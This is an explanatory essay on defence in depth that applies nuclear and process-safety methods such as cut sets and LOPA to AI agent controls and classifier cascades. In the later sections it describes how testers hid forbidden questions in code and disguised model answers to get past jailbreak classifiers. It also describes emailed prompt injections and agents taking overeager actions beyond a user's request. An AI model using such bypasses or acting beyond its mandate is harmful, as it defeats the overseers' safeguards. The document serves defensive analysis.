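# Defence in depth with unreliable components: overlapping and parallel controls

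## What defence in depth means

Defence in depth means putting several protective measures between a hazard and the harm it could do, so that the failure of any one measure is not enough to cause the harm. The term comes from warfare. Nuclear engineers adopted it in the 1950s, computer security specialists were using it by 2000, and several AI developers now cite it in their published safety frameworks. Part of its appeal is that no single measure has to be very good. Whether several mediocre measures together provide good protection depends on how they are arranged and what makes each one fail.

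### From trenches to reactors to networks

In the military sense, defence in depth means giving up ground on purpose. A commander spreads troops and fortifications over a deep zone instead of putting every soldier on one strong front line, where a single breach could lose everything. The commander expects the front to give way and the attackers to lose men, supplies and momentum as they advance, until they are weak enough for a counter-attack. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) places the origin of this idea "early in history". In *Defense in Depth*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency's historian Thomas Wellock starts at a later point, with the deep systems of interconnected trenches and strong points that the French and German armies built in the First World War.

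Safety engineers at the first plutonium production reactors, at Hanford in Washington State, borrowed the vocabulary during the Second World War. They feared a violent release of radiation and set up "lines of defense" against it: trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. Behind the backup shutdown system was a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have been first used in nuclear work in 1958, in a description of plutonium extraction at Hanford. Wellock traces its use for civilian reactors to a 1965 letter to Congress from Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.

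Defence in depth changed when it moved from warfare to reactor safety. A reactor operator can sacrifice the plant, as the last-ditch device would have done, but not the people outside it. An infantry division that has fought through two trench lines also reaches the third weaker than it began, whereas a leak or a wrong valve setting that gets past two safeguards may reach the third at full strength. The designer of a later safeguard therefore cannot count on the earlier ones to have reduced the problem, and has to plan for their complete failure. Delay is still valuable, as it was on the battlefield, because it gives staff time to act. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes that in most severe accidents a good deal of time passes between the first fault and the point where nobody can prevent damage to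 the reactor core.

The same group explained that a row of walls and casings around radioactive material was not enough, because something has to keep those barriers from overheating or bursting. The nuclear version of defence in depth therefore grew to cover equipment, procedures and people as well as barriers. It has five levels, which run from careful design to emergency response outside the plant. If one level fails, the next takes over, and the group called the independence of the levels a key element of the approach.

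General engineering has a looser version. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a ship with four reasonably reliable engines, which is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one engine, however much effort goes into that one. The spare engines provide redundancy. Using different types, such as diesel and nuclear steam, adds diversity and lowers the chance further. People often use "defence in depth" for either, and Drouin and colleagues found that even the NRC's own documents had defined the term inconsistently over the years, because different authors fitted it to their purpose. The NRC's 2012 glossary entry, *Defense-in-depth*, fairly states the common core as several independent and redundant layers, so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

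In computing, defence in depth again had to work against an enemy. In February 2000 the US military's Joint Staff issued a brochure on protecting its networks that compared them to medieval castles, with their ditches, rings of walls and towers. The idea was that an intruder who broke through one barrier would run straight into another. The brochure also warned that repeating the same method on each successive barrier may not work, because attackers have a variety of methods and defenders need a matching variety. This warning matters more against an intelligent opponent than against a burst pipe. Unlike a fault in a reactor, a hacker looks for the weakest entrance, and one who has learnt to get through one barrier can get through every identical one.

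### The Swiss cheese picture

The best-known illustration of defence in depth is the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed around 1990. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that shift, open and close over time. An accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through. Some holes are slips by a person on the spot. Others lie dormant for months, as when a pharmacy keeps two drugs in near-identical packaging on neighbouring shelves and nothing happens until somebody in a hurry picks up the wrong one. The model is useful, but it assumes that every slice covers the full width of the stack, so nothing can go round it, and that the holes in one slice are unrelated to the holes in the next. Real safeguards can violate either or both of these assumptions.

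### An AI agent and its four controls

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to take actions as well as answer questions. An example is an agent that reads its owner's incoming email and can send messages, run commands on a computer and change files. Anyone can email it, and an attacker can write text that looks like an instruction to forward the latest invoices or delete a folder. The agent can also do damage without being attacked, by misreading an honest request. Its owner has put four controls around it.

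- A **rule layer** compares each proposed action with fixed patterns, such as a list of forbidden commands. It is deterministic in the sense that it repeats its answers, not in the sense that anyone has proved them right.
- An **LLM judge**, a second language model, reads each proposed action and decides whether to allow it.
- A **sandbox** is a confined environment with limited access. A command that runs inside it should reach only the files and connections that the owner has left open.
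- A **human reviewer** approves or rejects certain actions before the agent carries them out.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, lists content filters, sandboxing and human oversight among the standard technical safeguards and gives a weakness for each. Some attacks get past filters. A sandbox keeps the agent from doing certain useful things directly. Human reviewers are slow and prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting what a machine proposes.

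A *control* is anything that can stop, limit or reveal a harmful event. *Layer* means the same thing, but is the more natural word when discussing several controls together. A *stack* is a set of layers used together. A *path* is one route by which a hazard, an error or an attack can lead to harm. The email agent has at least three: the messages it sends, the commands it runs and the files it changes.

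A *demand* is one occasion that calls on a control to act. A *miss* occurs when the control lets something harmful through, and a *false alarm* occurs when it stops something harmless. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 actions in a month, 20 of them harmful. The judge blocks 18 of the 20 and misses 2. It also blocks 50 of the 9,980 harmless actions. If only the harmful actions count as demands, the judge's *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand, is 2/20, or 0.1. Its false-alarm rate is 50/9,980, or about 0.5%. Although that rate is low, 50 of the 68 actions the judge blocked were harmless, and the owner will notice those first.

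The figure of 0.1 depends on both the judge and that month's mix of harmful actions. The same judge could have a much worse figure in a month with more skilful attackers. This problem affects any *probabilistic layer*, meaning a layer that people know only by its error rates. The judge and the human reviewer are both probabilistic layers.

Using several layers also makes it easier to estimate each component's probability of failure on demand. The IAEA's advisers pointed out that in a plant with several independent levels of defence, each component needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can estimate a moderate failure rate from past experience. If safety depends on one component that must almost never fail, there will be hardly any failures to count, so nobody can be sure that its failure rate is low enough. This argument depends on the levels being independent. The owner of the email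 agent ultimately cares about the *joint miss*, a harmful case that every layer on its path misses, and the layers' separate error rates do not determine how often that happens.

### Overlapping and parallel controls

Security writers have used "defence in depth" for two different arrangements. The US National Security Agency's *Defense in Depth*, an undated paper on protecting information systems, recommends both separately. Under "Defense in Multiple Places", the agency advises protection at several locations, because adversaries can attack from several points. Under "Layered Defenses", it advises placing several mechanisms between the adversary and one target, each of which must present "unique obstacles". A table in the paper combines the two, listing a first and a second line of defence for each of five classes of attack. Against an insider, for instance, the first line is physical and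 personnel security, and the second is access controls with an audit trail.

The two lines within a row are *overlapping controls*. They are on the same path, so one can stop what the other lets through. Controls from different rows are, at least as the table presents them, *parallel controls*. They guard different paths, so they cannot back one another up. An organisation needs both kinds. Adding a row closes a gap but does not strengthen the existing rows.

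Whether controls overlap or run in parallel determines whether buying different products helps. Zwicky, Cooper and Chapman (2000), in *Building Internet Firewalls*, consider an organisation that buys two different packet filters, devices that pass or drop network traffic according to set rules. If one filter sits behind the other, using different products helps, because traffic that exploits a flaw in the first still has to get past the second. If the filters are on separate entrances, an attacker needs a flaw in only one of them, and buying from two vendors gives the attacker two sets of flaws to choose from. Under the heading *Diversity of Defense*, the book calls this kind of mistake "diversity of weakness".

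The word "parallel" has opposite meanings in reliability diagrams and physical layouts. In a reliability diagram, engineers draw the parts of a system as blocks. They put blocks in series, one after another along a single line, if the system needs all of them to work, and in parallel, on side-by-side branches, if any one of them is enough. Two barriers that stand one behind the other therefore appear in parallel in the diagram, because either one can stop the harm by itself. Two guards at two separate doors appear in series, because the building is secure only if both do their job. From here on, "parallel" refers to controls on different paths, like the two guards.

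| Where the controls stand | Term | Harm gets through if | In a reliability diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| One behind another on the same path | Overlapping | all of them miss | in parallel |
| Each on a path of its own | Parallel | any one of them misses | in series |

### Same path, same misses

In their table of ways to reduce risk, Bengio and colleagues describe defence in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", arranged so that if one fails, others still work. The layers need to be both independent and overlapping, although the discussion after the table mentions only "independent safeguards". Its examples are vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone. Hand-washing does nothing against a virus that arrives through the air, and a mask does little against one that a finger carries from a door handle to the eye. Those two measures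 are largely parallel because they block different routes. The vaccine overlaps with both because it can still act after the virus has entered the body by either route.

Two controls overlap if they cover the same path to harm, and they are independent if they don't tend to miss the same cases. A pair can have one property without the other. For the email agent, a sandbox that confines commands and a reviewer who reads outgoing mail may fail for unrelated reasons, but only the reviewer can stop a message that leaks the invoices. Two LLM judges that check the same message one after the other overlap, but if the same misleading phrasing fools both, the second adds almost no protection.

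## How to tell overlapping controls from parallel ones

Finding out whether two controls miss the same cases takes testing, but an owner can usually work out at a desk, in three steps, whether they cover the same path.

1. List the paths to harm. It helps to start from the harm, such as the invoices reaching a stranger, and work backwards to everything that could bring it about.
2. Next to each path, write the controls that can act on it. A control earns a place only if it could stop, limit or reveal this particular harm after every earlier control had failed.
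3. Find the *minimal cut sets*. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of controls whose joint failure lets harm through. "Smallest" means that nothing in the set is surplus: if any one member works, the failure of the others is not enough.

If each control on a path can stop the harm by itself, the path has exactly one minimal cut set, which contains all the controls on it. A path whose set has only one member has no depth, however many controls the system has elsewhere, and if the set is empty, harm gets through without anything failing. Stacks that act only when several controls agree have different minimal cut sets.

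### Five controls, arranged two ways

Suppose a system has five paths and five controls, A to E. Each control misses 5% of the harmful attempts it checks. At first, each control guards one path. An attacker makes one attempt on every path. All five controls hold with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the attacker gets through somewhere with probability 22.6%.

Now suppose each control can cover two paths, and the owner arranges them in a ring so that every path has two.

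| Path | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A and B |
| 2 | B | B and C |
| 3 | C | C and D |
| 4 | D | D and E |
| 5 | E | E and A |

If misses are independent, both controls on a path miss with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The chance that at least one of the five attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.9975⁵, or about 1.24%. This assumes that a control's verdicts on its two paths are independent. If each control is instead either working or broken for the whole attack, harm gets through when two neighbours in the ring are broken together, and the chance falls only slightly, to about 1.19%.

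Rearranging the controls has cut the risk by a factor of about 18 without the owner buying anything new. There are still five minimal cut sets, but each now contains two controls instead of one, so losing any one control no longer opens a path.

The improvement has drawbacks. Each control has twice as much to check, and each harmless action now faces two chances of a false alarm. Each control must also work as well on its second path as on its first, which is hard for one designed for a particular job. The 1.2% figure holds only if the two controls on each path fail independently. If they miss exactly the same cases, each path is back to 5% and the total to 22.6%.

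When one danger gets all the attention, organisations drift into a third arrangement, in which all five controls are on path 1. The chance of an attacker getting through that path falls to about 3 in 10 million, but the attacker can use any of the other four paths, which have no controls.

### The email agent's table

Whether the email agent's four controls overlap or are parallel depends on how the owner has set them up. Suppose the rule layer's patterns list only forbidden commands. The judge reads every proposed action. The sandbox confines commands but has one open connection, to a file-sharing site the agent needs for its work. The reviewer sees only outgoing messages. The agent changes files with a separate tool that works directly on the owner's folders, outside the sandbox.

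| Path to harm | Rule layer | LLM judge | Sandbox | Human reviewer | Minimal cut set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message leaks the invoices | no | yes | no | yes | judge and reviewer |
| A command wipes the owner's disk | yes | yes | yes | no | rule layer, judge and sandbox |
| A command uploads the invoices over the open connection | no | yes | no | no | judge |
| The file tool deletes a folder | no | yes | no | no | judge |

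The judge is a single point of failure on two of the four paths, and it is the only minimal cut set for the agent as a whole. Harm also gets through if the judge and the reviewer both fail, but that cut set is not minimal because the judge's failure alone exposes the files. If the judge misses one harmful action in ten, as in the earlier example, and does no better on file changes, then one harmful file change in ten succeeds, even with a stronger sandbox or a more careful reviewer.

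The two rows about commands show how much depends on the first step. A single row for "commands" would have listed three controls and hidden the upload. The sandbox acts on commands, but it doesn't stop one that uses the connection the owner left open.

Fuel depots have the same problem. The Process Safety Leadership Group wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* after petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005 and the vapour exploded. The guidance points out that a bund, the wall round a storage tank that holds in spilt fuel, can keep petrol out of the ground but does not prevent a vapour cloud. Whether the bund counts as a layer therefore depends on which harm the row is about.

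### Two alarms on one gauge

Chemical engineers have a formal method for the second step, called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). It grew out of arguments about how many protective layers a plant needed and how strong they had to be. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's handbook *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) says that the loudest or most persistent person occasionally settled these arguments.

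As AIChE's *LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, explains, analysts take one pair of cause and consequence at a time. They estimate how often the cause occurs and multiply by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each layer that stands in the way:

frequency of harm = frequency of the cause × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Analysts often multiply by other probabilities too, such as the chance that spilt fuel ignites, and compare the result with a limit the company has set.

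The multiplication is valid only if the layers are separate, so LOPA has strict rules for which safeguards may be included. A safeguard must prevent the consequence when it works, be independent of the cause and of the other layers' components, and be auditable. AIChE's glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* has a longer list of seven attributes, including access security and management of change. Those two are easy to overlook when the "layer" is a setting that an administrator can switch off.

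The fuel storage guidance divides an alarm layer into four elements: a sensor that detects the rising fuel, an annunciator that raises the alarm, an operator who responds, and a final element, such as a valve, that stops the flow. For full independence, all four must differ from those in every other layer and from whatever started the problem. There must also be enough time to complete the response. A detector that detects an overflow is only part of a layer if nobody can close a valve before the vapour ignites.

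Suppose that a tank has two high-level alarms, with separate sirens, operators and valves, but both take their reading from one gauge. Each alarm fails if the gauge fails or if the rest of its own chain fails. Both therefore fail if

gauge fails, or (rest of chain 1 fails and rest of chain 2 fails).

The shared gauge is a minimal cut set of one, meaning that its failure alone disables both alarms. If the gauge and the rest of each alarm's chain fail independently, each on 5% of demands, then each alarm fails on about 10% of demands. Two alarms with separate gauges would both fail on about 1% of demands, but these two both fail on about 5%, almost always because the gauge fails.

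In LOPA, analysts usually count the pair as one layer, at 0.1. This is conservative, since the second chain does some good, but it needs no further analysis. An analyst who wants partial credit for the second chain can model the shared parts explicitly, which the guidance allows with careful justification.

Whether controls are treated as overlapping or parallel has a large effect on the final figure. In one of the guidance's examples, a worker does a task once a week and gets it wrong one time in a hundred, which makes 0.52 errors a year. If each error would overfill a tank unless an alarm worked, two alarms that each fail one time in ten would reduce the rate to one overfill in about 190 years, compared with one in about 19 years for a single alarm.

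Sharing is worse when the gauge causes the overfill by reading low while the tank keeps filling. Both alarms have then failed before they are needed, and the guidance allows no credit for either. *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, quotes a similar rule from the industry standard: a safety system must not share a device with the ordinary control system if that device's failure could both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis has found the overall risk acceptable.

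People who know these rules still break them. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies that British fuel storage sites had sent to the regulator, seven of them in detail. Many of the studies failed to show that their layers were independent, and the same level device or controller often seemed to serve more than one layer.

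"Company G" listed failure of its automatic tank gauge as a cause of overfilling, then counted the same gauge's alarms as protection against overfilling. It claimed a failure probability of 0.3 for those alarms, so removing them from the calculation more than triples the estimated risk from gauge failure. The company also divided its estimated risk by ten for staff training, the site fire alarm and emergency procedures. The reviewers thought none of these belonged in the calculation.

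Chambers and colleagues accepted the documents as written and did not visit the sites, so some layers may have been more separate than the documents showed. Even so, the studies were written for a regulator after a major explosion, mostly by consultants. An informal list of AI safeguards is unlikely to be prepared more carefully.

The email agent could easily have a shared gauge, such as a summary that the agent writes of its own action. If the judge and the reviewer both read that summary instead of the action itself, one misleading summary can defeat both. The table above gives the message path a cut set with two members, but a shared summary would add another with only one.

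### Levels that assume the last one failed

Nuclear engineers give each layer of safeguards a different stage of an accident to deal with, rather than starting with a list of safeguards and asking which are distinct. In 1996, the IAEA's advisers set out five levels, each after the first designed for the case where the previous one has failed.

| Level | What has already gone wrong | Purpose | Main means |
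|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, good construction and operation |
| 2 | The plant has left normal operation | Bring it back and detect failures | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | An accident has begun, of a kind the designers planned for | Keep it within the limits they planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
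| 4 | The accident is worse than they planned for | Stop it progressing and limit the consequences | Additional equipment, accident management |
| 5 | A significant amount of radioactive material has escaped | Reduce the harm to people outside | Off-site emergency response |

Redundancy within a level differs from adding another level. A plant may have several emergency cooling pumps at level 3 so that the level still works if one fails. But the pumps all do the same job in the same way, so none of them helps in an accident that cooling water cannot control. Level 4 is for such accidents. Extra pumps cannot guarantee that the designers foresaw the right accident at level 3, and level 4 does not depend on their having done so.

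A plant needs both overlapping and parallel controls, and neither makes up for a lack of the other. In *Successive evolutions of the Defence in depth concept*, a presentation by an IAEA safety officer, Poulat (2013) insisted that independence between levels does not replace independence between the duplicates inside one level. A stronger level also does not excuse a weaker one elsewhere. According to the 1996 advice, having several elements of defence is no reason to keep running a plant when one of them is missing.

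However, Poulat called it unrealistic to assign every piece of equipment to a single level, and warned that trying could add useless complexity. International rules call for independence "as far as is practicable", but Poulat admitted that it is unclear how much independence this requires.

For some events, there might be no feasible independent level to deal with the failure, as when the steel vessel that holds the reactor core suddenly bursts. The 1996 advice for such cases is to take several precautions against the event itself, such as choosing the materials carefully, inspecting the vessel and allowing extra safety margins. In terms of cut sets, the vessel is a set with one member. Engineers know about it and cannot remove it, so they try to make its failure rare.

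Some new reactor designs do not fit the scheme easily. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), an addendum on small modular reactors, keeps the five levels as the starting point for every design. But some of these reactors are so compact that one system may have to serve several purposes, which could make the levels less independent. In others, "core melt" has no clear meaning, so level 4 needs a new definition. The advisers did not want designers to conclude that they could leave out a level, but accepted that they might reduce the measures at a level if they could justify it.

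By this standard, the email agent's controls are lopsided, because all four are meant to prevent or contain a harmful action and none helps after one has succeeded. If the owner kept a copy of every file before the agent changed it, the file path would gain a control designed for cases where the judge was wrong. The owner could restore the copy even if nobody had recognised the harm in advance. The minimal cut set for deleted folders would grow to two, provided that the agent could not delete the copies as well. Copies would not help with a leaked invoice, because a stranger would already have read it.

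### Disputed cases

People disagree about what counts as a layer. In physical security, depth usually means a fence, then a locked door, then a vault. In *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, Gregoire argues that these barriers are not independent layers, because they all serve to detect or delay an intruder and are useless without guards to respond. On this view, several barriers give useful redundancy within a function, but they provide much less than the five levels do.

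A made-up example suggests that Gregoire is right about the path as a whole. Suppose an intruder needs 1 minute to get through the fence, 3 for the door and 6 for the vault. The fence and the door have alarms that sound when the intruder starts on them, and the guards arrive 8 minutes after the first alarm. If everything works, they have 2 minutes to spare. If the fence alarm fails, the door alarm still leaves 9 minutes, which is enough, so the two alarms back each other up. But if somebody has left the door unlocked, the intruder needs only 7 minutes in all and gets away. The intruder also gets away if the vault is open. The door, the vault and the guards are each a minimal cut set of one. The defence needs both the door and the vault to hold, even though they stand one behind the other and look like overlapping controls.

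The rule that controls on the same path back one another up applies only to controls that can each stop the harm alone. When barriers only buy time, their delays add up, and whether losing one matters depends on how much time is left over. If the vault had taken 15 minutes to open, the unlocked door would not have mattered. Gregoire proposes giving security the full five levels, each with its own objectives and means, in both cyber and physical security.

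A related complaint is that managers call layers "backups" when the layers have different purposes. ASIS's *Lessons for Layering*, an article for security managers by Roger Johnston of Argonne National Laboratory, gives the example of a government site with a perimeter fence and tamper-indicating seals on its valuable assets. The fence keeps outsiders out. The seals reveal tampering by insiders, who come in through the gate with a badge. If the fence fails, the seals will not keep anyone out, and if the seals fail, the fence will not stop an insider. (Johnston also uses the word "parallel", but for several measures at the same spot, which in the terms used here would often overlap.)

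The complaint is fair, although the example is not as clear-cut as it seems. An outsider who climbs the fence and opens a sealed container also breaks the seal, so the seal backs up the fence against unnoticed theft, but not against intrusion onto the site. Whether one control backs up another depends on the harm in question, which the table requires its author to name.

Other security practitioners think that separate layers are not enough and that controls should interlock. For instance, a system could require a second proof of identity only when it detects an unusual login. Most users would never see the extra check, but the system would lose some depth. Suppose the detector misses 20% of hostile logins and the extra check misses 5% of those it is applied to. If the check ran on every login, it would let 5% of hostile logins through. If it ran only when the detector raised a flag, it would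 stop 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, and let 24% through. The detector then acts as the sensor for the check, so the two count as one layer in LOPA.

The owner can avoid this problem with another kind of interlocking, which places a detector just behind a preventive control to look for exactly what that control should have stopped. The detector can act even if the first control detects nothing, and its alerts are evidence that the first control has failed. For the email agent, the detector could be a program that searches sent mail for invoice numbers. It would find some leaks only after they happened, but the owner would learn that the judge and the reviewer had both missed something.

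### When to buy a parallel control

When a path has no control at all, adding a parallel control to cover it is still the right choice, rather than adding more depth elsewhere.

Suppose the owner can add one more control that misses 5% of harmful attempts, independently of the others. On an unguarded path, it stops 95% of harmful attempts. On a path that already has two such controls, only 0.25% of attempts reach it, and it stops 95% of those, or about 0.24% of the total. The guarded path would have to face 400 times as many attempts, or attempts 400 times as harmful, before a third layer there did as much good. For a path with one existing control, the ratio is 20. These ratios shrink if the existing controls miss more than 5% or tend to miss the same cases, but they would have to shrink a great deal before the guarded path became the better place for the new control.

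The ratios apply only if harmful attempts occur on each path at a fixed rate, as accidents roughly do. An attacker who knows the system will use a path that has no control, so a third layer on the guarded path will not stop them. A second layer on the weakest path is worth adding only once every path has at least one control.

Open paths are often hard to notice. The fuel storage guidance warns about routes out of a bund that "may not be immediately obvious". Boreholes drilled through the floor to monitor groundwater can let spilt petrol reach it more easily. A rainwater drain may depend on somebody remembering to shut a valve after heavy rain. Animals burrow into earth walls. These routes don't appear on a list of safeguards, and doubling the thickness of the bund walls would not affect them. An assessor is more likely to find them by working backwards from the harm than by starting from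 the equipment.

Closing a path can also take less work than guarding it. The email agent's upload path has only one control, while its outgoing messages already have two. The upload path is therefore a better place to start than a second judge for outgoing messages, even though a leak in a message would be the most embarrassing. If the agent can manage without the file-sharing site, closing the connection removes that row from the table without adding another control that could fail.

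## How the rule for combining layers changes the result

Adding a second LLM judge to check the same outgoing message can make a leak less likely if either judge can block the message, but more likely if blocking it requires both to object.

### Four rules for the same filters

Suppose two filters check every action the email agent proposes. Each misses 10% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

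If either filter can stop an action, a harmful action gets through only when both miss it, with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A harmless action has to get past both filters, with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%, so the pair wrongly stops 3.96% of harmless actions.

A system that stops an action only when both filters flag it will stop 81% of harmful actions (0.9 × 0.9). The other 19% get through, nearly twice as many as with one filter, but false stops fall to 0.04% (0.02 × 0.02).

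A majority vote needs at least three filters, because a majority of two is both of them. With a third filter of the same quality, a harmful action gets through when two or three of the filters miss it:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The same calculation gives a false-stop rate of 0.12%. Both kinds of error are less frequent with the vote than with a single filter, but the vote requires three filters.

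In a cascade, the first filter checks every action and the second checks only those the first has flagged. The system stops an action only if both filters flag it, so the error rates are again 19% and 0.04%. The advantage is less work for the second filter, which may be much slower and more expensive. If the agent proposes 10,000 actions in a month and 20 are harmful, as in the earlier example, the second filter checks only the 218 or so that the first has flagged.

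| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Harmful actions let through, of 20 | Harmless actions stopped, of 9,980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10% | 2% | 2 | 200 |
| Either of two can stop | 1% | 3.96% | 0.2 | 395 |
| Both of two must agree | 19% | 0.04% | 3.8 | 4 |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.12% | 0.6 | 12 |
| Cascade of two | 19% | 0.04% | 3.8 | 4 |

The minimal cut sets differ in the same way. If either filter can stop an action, the only minimal cut set contains both filters. If both must agree to stop it, each filter is a minimal cut set by itself, so a cascade has two single points of failure, compared with one for a lone filter. In the vote, every pair of filters is a minimal cut set.

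A designer can recover most of the detection a cascade loses by making the first filter oversensitive. Suppose it missed only 1% of harmful actions but flagged 10% of harmless ones. The cascade would then miss 10.9% of harmful actions, close to the second filter's own miss rate, and wrongly stop 0.2% of harmless ones. The second filter would have to read only about a tenth of all actions. But however sensitive the first filter is, the cascade cannot catch anything that the second filter would have let through.

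If the filters miss exactly the same cases, the pair in which either can stop an action misses 10% instead of 1%, but the cascade misses 10% instead of 19%. Overlap lowers the cascade's miss rate because a cascade misses every case that either filter misses.

### Two-stage classifiers in use

Test results clearly show the effect of a cascade in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, originally the default, the agent asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users tire of this and stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts its input into categories) makes most of these decisions instead. According to the website samsen-knowledge, the classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons step by step about the actions that the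 first has flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning, which might lead it to allow something it should block.

gu-log (2026), another website, reports the results of Anthropic's tests. "Overeager" actions are ones that go beyond what the user asked for.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
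| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. That is only five or six actions, because the test had just 52 examples, so the 17% miss rate is a rough figure. Misses also rose in the larger test, where they tripled.

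The trade makes sense for an agent that works for hours. If a task takes 200 harmless tool calls and false alarms are independent, a false alarm rate of 8.5% per call makes at least one almost certain. At 0.4%, the agent has a 45% chance of finishing without any.

A classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions may also be better than a tired user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports fewer harmful actions in auto mode than with manual approval. The comparison covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, so it leaves out any harm the pipeline missed.

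Anthropic has also used classifiers against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get forbidden help out of a model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) described a system with one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer, either of which could block the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of that system with three successors. Testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a method that worked on more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

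| System | Who can stop an exchange | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Either | 100 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | That one | 150 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Both must flag | 27.8 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
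| Probe, then a larger classifier | Probe must flag, then a weighted average decides | 3.5 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

By the arithmetic above, the first system had the best rule for catching attacks, but it did worst. Testers hid a forbidden question from the prompt classifier by scattering its pieces through a block of computer code, and had the model disguise its answer to get past the other classifier. Neither classifier saw both the prompt and the answer. A single classifier that read both did better, but the comparison rests on only two successful attacks, and this classifier also used a larger model to read the answers.

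The third system is a plain cascade. Its first stage passes about 10% of traffic to the second and uses about a third as much computation. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests, which would explain why the discovery rate did not rise. Computation fell by a factor of 5.4, but a factor of three came from a more efficient second-stage model rather than from the cascade.

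Refusals fell only slightly, from 0.038% to 0.036%. If the two stages had raised false alarms independently, a first stage that passed on only a tenth of traffic should have cut false alarms about tenfold. The most likely explanation is that the first stage also flags nearly every exchange that the second stage flags. The comparison is imperfect, because some refusals were presumably correct and the two systems used different models. Still, a cascade reduces false alarms only to the extent that its stages flag different harmless exchanges, and here they seem to have mostly flagged the same ones.

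The fourth system's first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside the model as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already computed those numbers. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score is 55% the probe's and 45% the classifier's. The system can therefore block an exchange even if the classifier alone would have allowed it. For example, if positive scores mean "harmful" and the system blocks anything above zero, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 combine to give 0.65, and the exchange is blocked. But an exchange that the probe fails to flag never reaches the classifier, so the probe remains a single point of failure within this system. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

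OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a cascade whose first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model determines whether it is dangerous enough to withhold. The system scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer. The first tier caught 96% of biology content, and the second caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in its own test.

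Multiplying the two tiers' catch rates gives about 80%, but that is not the system's catch rate, because OpenAI tested the first tier on a sample resembling ordinary traffic and the second on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Even so, an attacker who can disguise a biology question as something else does not need to fool the reasoning model.

An attacker has to get past the model's own refusals, since the model can refuse regardless of what the monitors decide. But the attacker then has to fool only the easier of the two monitoring tiers, because getting past either one defeats the pair. OpenAI calls these protections defence in depth, but its card overstates the depth by listing three obstacles and saying that an attacker would have to bypass the refusals and "all layers of system protection".

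OpenAI partly closed this gap for GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the first tier now contains several topical classifiers, some of which read the model's internal activity, and content goes to the reasoning model if any of them flags it. This combines two rules, since any classifier can escalate content but the reasoning model must agree before the system blocks it. With two of the filters from the first example in the first tier and one in the second, misses would fall from 19% to 10.9%, while false stops would rise only from 0.04% to 0.08%. The second tier would account for almost all the remaining misses.

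### Escalation as a third verdict

So far each layer has either blocked or allowed an action, but many layers can also escalate it to a person. Suppose the email agent's judge evaluates 20 harmful actions, blocks 12, allows 2 and escalates 6 to the human reviewer. Its miss rate is 10% if escalations count as catches and 40% if they count as misses. In one set of measurements of AI safeguards, changing only this scoring rule reversed five conclusions.

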